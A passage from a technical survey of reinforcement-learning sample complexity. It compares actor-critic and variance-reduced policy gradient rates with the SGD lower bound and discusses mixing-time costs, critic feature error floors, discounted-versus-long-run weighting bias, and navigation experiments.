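| Natural actor-critic (Xu and colleagues) | ε_opt⁻³log(1/ε_opt) | Correlated, with restarts | Approximation error, disputed floor |
| Single-timescale (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues) | ε_opt⁻³ | Independent | c and λ stay positive |
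| STORM critic with buffer (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues) | ε_opt⁻² | Independent, plus stored data | c and λ stay positive, growing memory |
| Off-policy (Hamza and Chen) | Õ(ε_opt⁻²) | One trajectory | Some policy makes the chain irreducible |

### Why no method can beat ε_opt⁻²

The lower bound comes from a statistical limit on estimating probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a problem that has two states and one action. The first state gives a reward of 1 per transition, and the agent stays there with probability p. Otherwise the agent moves to the second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The value of the first state is 1/(1 − γp).

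With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9630, the value is 7.50. Raising p to 0.9674 raises the value to 7.73. A learner that estimates the value to within 0.1 can tell the two cases apart. But it sees only whether the agent stayed or left, and the two probabilities differ by 0.0044. The random error in the observed frequency shrinks to that size after about 1,850 transitions. Halving the allowed error in the value halves the difference in p and quadruples the number of transitions.

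The horizon matters too. A change in p changes the value by about 1/(1 − γ)² times as much, so the learner must detect a difference of order (1 − γ)²ε_opt. The variance of each observation is of order 1 − γ. Dividing the variance by the squared difference gives (1 − γ)⁻³ε_opt⁻² transitions. With S states and A actions, any one action could be slightly better than the learner thinks, so it has to test every pair. The full bound is of order

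SA/((1 − γ)³ε_opt²),

up to a logarithm.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) first proved this bound in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. It holds even if the learner can request a transition from any state and action from a simulator. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants that also covers learners that choose each request based on earlier results and return randomised policies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even with a single state, finding an action within ε_opt of the best of K takes about K/ε_opt² samples.

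*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) analyses a learner that estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then computes the best policy for the estimated model. When ε_opt is at most 1, the learner's sample complexity matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, including the dependence on S, A and γ. In the example with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε_opt⁻² is 20,000 before constants, compared with about 6 × 10²¹ for the actor-critic method of Hamza and Chen.

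This bound has the same exponent as the ε⁻² lower bound for SGD, but the two are unrelated. The SGD bound multiplies the number of links in a chain by the number of samples needed to find each one. The two-state problem has no chain, and its entire ε_opt⁻² factor comes from estimating one number. The corresponding step in the SGD bound is finding a single link, which takes only σ²/ε samples, or σ²/δ² in terms of the gradient norm δ.

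The hard problem for SGD is a chain that needs more dimensions as ε shrinks, while the hard reinforcement-learning problem needs only two states for every ε_opt. The SGD bound also applies only to algorithms that learn about the function through the oracle. The reinforcement-learning bound covers any algorithm that uses the transitions, including the counting method, which never computes a policy gradient.

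## What matching the SGD rate shows about an actor-critic method

Comparing an actor-critic method with SGD is informative when both have an ε⁻² rate, but the comparison leaves out several large sources of overhead. The matching rate also does not show that the actor-critic method is optimal. No method can beat ε⁻² on general smooth non-convex functions, but for some common classes of policies, an actor-critic method with this rate is not optimal.

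### The case for the comparison

Olshevsky and Gharesifard use ε⁻² as the benchmark because an actor with a perfect critic would run SGD on −J. A real method also needs data to train its critic. If it still needs only ε⁻² samples, learning the critic does not worsen the exponent. The ε^(−5/2) rate of two-timescale methods is worse, by a factor of 100 at ε = 0.0001 with constants set to one.

The main reason for using a critic is to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates, and the exponent does not reflect this reduction. SGD's bound of ΔLσ²/ε² is proportional to that variance, σ². In the earlier two-action example, adding 10 to both rewards multiplied the variance by 441, and subtracting a good baseline removed the variance. A critic that supplies such a baseline can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of hundreds, but the method can have the same exponent even if its critic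 doesn't reduce the variance.

### What one sample costs

The single-timescale method of Olshevsky and Gharesifard uses two independent draws per step. For the actor's draw, the agent follows the policy from a starting state for a random number of transitions, about 1/(1 − γ) on average, and keeps the last state and action. For the critic's draw, it follows the policy until the distribution of the state is close to the long-run distribution, and keeps only the end of the path.

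The number of transitions needed for the critic's draw depends on the mixing time, which is the number of transitions after which the state's distribution is within 1/4 of its long-run limit from any starting state. The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of states. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) uses the standard fact that this distance is at most 2^(−j) after j mixing times.

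An error in the distribution biases the critic proportionally, and the squared bias may be at most about ε. Ignoring constants, the error must therefore fall to √ε, which takes about ½log₂(1/ε) mixing times. With a mixing time of 100 transitions and ε = 0.01, the critic needs four mixing times, or 400 transitions. At γ = 0.99, the actor's draw adds another 100. At ε = 0.0001, the critic needs seven mixing times, so each step takes 800 transitions instead of 500. The number of transitions per step grows like log(1/ε), so a bound of O(ε⁻²) draws becomes Õ(ε⁻²) transitions.

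Paczolay and colleagues count trajectories. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro count actor updates, and the number of critic steps before each update grows over time. The table converts 10,000 of each unit into transitions, using the same γ, mixing time and ε = 0.01 for each.

| Unit | Transitions per unit | Transitions for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Transition on one continuing trajectory | 1 | 10,000 |
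| Trajectory with random stopping | 100 | 1 million |
| One actor draw and one critic draw | 500 | 5 million |
| Actor update number k, after k critic draws | About 400k | 20 billion |

The table does not rank the methods, because their bounds also have different constants. Analyses that use every transition of one trajectory avoid the conversion, but their bounds have extra logarithmic factors.

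### The floor left by the critic's features

Actor-critic bounds include an error floor caused by imperfect features, which SGD with unbiased gradients does not have. This floor can be as large as the gradient. Suppose again that action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and the policy picks A with probability p. Suppose also that the critic has a single feature, which equals 1 for both actions. TD learning then converges to the average reward p as the value of both actions, however much data it sees. The actor therefore multiplies every score by the same number, and its average update is zero because the scores average zero. At p = 0.5 the true squared derivative is 0.0625, but the policy stays where it started apart from random drift. REINFORCE would keep improving the policy because it uses the actual rewards.

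Adding features can lower the error floor, but it also makes the critic harder to train. If the critic has d features and the feature vectors have length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product is at most 1/d. The constant λ, which controls how fast TD learning converges, is then at most 2/d. Olshevsky and Gharesifard's bound grows like λ⁻² when the other constants are fixed. Going from 10 features to 100 lowers the upper limit on λ from 0.2 to 0.02, which can multiply the required number of samples by 100.

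Another way to lower the floor is to rely less on the critic. Dong and colleagues divide one long trajectory into frames of T transitions. Their actor adds up the actual discounted rewards until the end of the frame and uses the critic only for what comes after. The average weight on that final estimate is

γ(1 − γ^T)/((1 − γ)T),

or about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000. An ordinary one-step TD error gives the next state's estimate a weight of 0.99. The bias from the critic thus shrinks like 1/T, but each policy update now takes T transitions.

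### Mixing under every policy

The conversion from draws to transitions relies on the usual assumption that the states mix at a uniform rate under every policy. Even a problem with two states can violate it. If a policy switches between them with probability q at each transition, the distance from the long-run distribution after t transitions is ½|1 − 2q|^t. The mixing time is 35 transitions at q = 0.01 and about 3,500 at q = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. At q = 1, the state alternates forever, so its distribution never settles.

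A softmax policy with unbounded parameters can come arbitrarily close to either extreme. Bounding the parameters satisfies the assumption, but the resulting constant may be very large. For example, if q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ must stay between −10 and 10, the mixing time can still reach about 7,600.

Some analyses assume uniform mixing only for the policies the algorithm visits. Hamza and Chen call this circular, because checking the assumption requires knowing how those policies behave, and the convergence proof that would establish their behaviour relies on the assumption. Their own off-policy method needs only one suitable policy to exist, but their proof covers only tabular problems.

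For long-run average reward, the mixing time is a real cost and not just a feature of the proofs. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy with about

SA·t_mix/ε_opt²

samples from a simulator, up to logarithms. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and t_mix bounds the mixing times of all policies. An existing lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can avoid the factor t_mix in the worst case. For discounted returns, by contrast, a learner with a simulator can reach the optimal rate without any mixing assumption. There the mixing time enters because of how actor-critic methods collect their data.

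### Whether the SGD lower bound applies to policies

The SGD lower bound applies to algorithms that query an oracle for information about an arbitrary smooth function. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the return, which is a special kind of function, and the agent observes more than noisy gradients of it.

The ε⁻² lower bound fails for tabular softmax policies because a learner can output an ε-stationary policy without collecting any data. The learner chooses an arbitrary action in each state and makes its parameter so large that the policy picks it with probability very close to 1. The other actions then contribute little to the gradient because they are so rare. The chosen action also contributes little, because its value is almost the same as the policy's average value in that state, so its advantage is close to zero. Since such a policy may be terrible, ε-stationarity is a weak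 target, and any meaningful lower bound has to rule out this strategy.

One way is to use policies that cannot become deterministic, such as the Gaussian policies in the ε⁻² bound of Paczolay and colleagues. However, that bound covers only learners that cannot observe states and actions.

Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, explain that the hidden information matters because an agent that sees states, actions and rewards can use importance weights to evaluate the gradient at several policies from one trajectory. They also describe how this changes the exponent under weak gradient domination. In that setting, Masiha and colleagues proved that methods restricted to noisy gradients of bounded variance need at least ε_opt⁻³ samples in the worst case. The variance-reduced policy gradient method of Cesani and colleagues needs only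 Õ(ε_opt⁻²) trajectories if the scores are bounded. A policy gradient method that only matched SGD would therefore need about 1/ε_opt times as many trajectories as theirs.

Cesani and colleagues also prove a lower bound for ordinary decision processes. On a class of problems with gradient domination, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

R_max²/((1 − γ)²ε_opt²)

trajectories to reach an expected gap of ε_opt. At 1/(1 − γ) transitions per trajectory, this gives the same factor of (1 − γ)⁻³ as the lower bound for tabular problems.

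Their result concerns the optimality gap, but it also has a consequence for stationary policies. Suppose the hard problems satisfy gradient domination, meaning that the gap is at most χ‖∇J‖. A method that reduces the expected gradient norm to √ε then also reduces the expected gap to at most χ√ε, which takes at least on the order of 1/(χ²ε) trajectories. If χ does not grow as ε shrinks, finding an ε-stationary policy therefore takes at least about ε⁻¹ trajectories. The data-free trick fails under gradient domination because poor policies must have large gradients.

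For policies with bounded scores, variance-reduced policy gradient methods find ε-stationary policies with about ε^(−3/2) trajectories. An actor-critic method that needs ε⁻² is therefore not optimal for these policies, at least in its dependence on ε. It appears to be an open question whether some wider class, such as Gaussian policies, requires ε⁻². No known lower bound shows that it does for a learner that observes ordinary trajectories.

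### A faster rate with a remaining floor

Dong and colleagues apply variance reduction to actor-critic methods on a single trajectory. The actor follows a STORM average of the gradient estimates from successive frames, and importance weights correct the momentum for each change of policy.

With steps of fixed length, the bound on the average gradient norm after K policy updates contains a part that shrinks like K^(−1/3). With steps proportional to the averaged gradient, that part shrinks only like K^(−1/4). Reducing the square of this part to ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−3/2) updates with fixed-length steps and ε⁻² with proportional steps. Fixed-length steps help because they keep the importance weights bounded and because, as with normalised SGD, the gradient error enters the proof only to the first power. Without the importance correction, fixed-length steps also give only K^(−1/4).

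Neither rate guarantees convergence all the way to a stationary point. One remaining error comes from the critic and from the state in which each frame starts, and it shrinks like 1/T. Another does not shrink with K or T. It arises because the gradient of the discounted return weights states at time t by γ^t, while a long trajectory visits states with their long-run frequencies.

This mismatch can even reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the agent starts in state X, and every later state is X with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. Action A pays 6 in X and −1 in Y, while action B always pays 0. The policy picks A with the same probability p in both states. At γ = 0.9, X has a discounted weight of 0.19, so the return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

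p(0.19 × 6 − 0.81) = 0.33p.

The long-run frequencies instead give p(0.1 × 6 − 0.9) = −0.3p, so an actor that weights all transitions equally will lower p when it should raise it. Longer frames do not help, because this chain mixes in a single transition.

Dong and colleagues note that many practical implementations share this bias, and that removing it requires sampling differently. One option, if the environment allows resets, is to restart the trajectory with probability 1 − γ. Average-reward methods do not have this bias because their objective uses the long-run frequencies.

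The K^(−1/3) rate holds for a fixed frame length. Keeping every error except the mismatch to at most δ requires frames of at least about 1/δ transitions. Longer frames make the importance weights more variable, and the constant for this effect grows in proportion to T. Dong and colleagues calculate the total number of transitions for several choices. The table leaves out constants and uses δ = 0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.01.

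| Fixed-length steps | Frame length | Updates | Transitions | At δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected momentum, schedule from the theorem | δ⁻¹ | δ^(−9/2) | δ^(−11/2) | 316,000 |
| Corrected momentum, tuned for δ | δ⁻¹ | δ^(−7/2) | δ^(−9/2) | 31,600 |
| No momentum | δ⁻² | δ⁻² | δ⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

The version without momentum needs the fewest transitions. It averages out the noise within long frames, so it can take larger steps. It needs on the order of ε⁻² transitions, the same rate as SGD, while the tuned momentum version needs on the order of ε^(−9/4).

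These are upper bounds, and the momentum method may do better in practice. Dong and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis of the importance weights could make the constant grow more slowly with T. If the constant grew only like √T, the tuned momentum version would also need about δ⁻⁴ transitions. The faster rate per update therefore does not yet show that the method needs less data.

### What experiments add

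A convergence rate does not show which stationary point a method reaches. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) points out that the point could even be a minimum of the return.

Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro compared three critics on a navigation task. A point agent had to move from (2, 2) to a small region around (−2, −2) without hitting an obstacle in the middle or leaving a disc of radius 4. It received −11 for each step outside the permitted area, −0.1 for each step in the target region and −1 for every other step. They ran each critic 100 times and counted a 200-step trajectory as solved if its total reward exceeded −180.

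| Critic | Predicted actor updates in continuous spaces | Observed speed | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated gradient TD | ε^(−5/2) | Fastest | No better on average than the initial random policy |
| Gradient TD | ε⁻³ | Slowest | Consistently solved the task |
| Ordinary TD | ε⁻⁴ | In between | In between |

The critic with the best predicted rate produced the worst policy. Ordinary TD also converged faster than its bound suggested. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro think this may be because their grid of features made the task resemble a finite one, for which their bound is ε⁻².

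The measure of convergence makes this result hard to interpret. The experiment approximated the gradient's norm by how much the sampled actions differed in direction from the policy's mean action. That difference shrinks whenever the policy's parameters grow, whether or not the policy is good, so the accelerated method may simply have committed early to poor directions. The critics also used different step-size schedules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of acceleration.

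The workshop version by Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro, *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic for Reinforcement Learning*, used a larger obstacle and 50-step trajectories for evaluation. The accelerated critic again converged quickly, but its average reward never reached the level that counted as solved. However, a run stopped early if the estimated gradient norm fell below 0.2, which could have left the agent with a poor policy.

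Methods with better exponents can also perform well. Cesani and colleagues compared several variance-reduced policy gradient methods with existing ones and found that a version of STORM with bounded importance weights used samples most efficiently. Their experiments used fixed-length episodes, while their theorem assumes random stopping.
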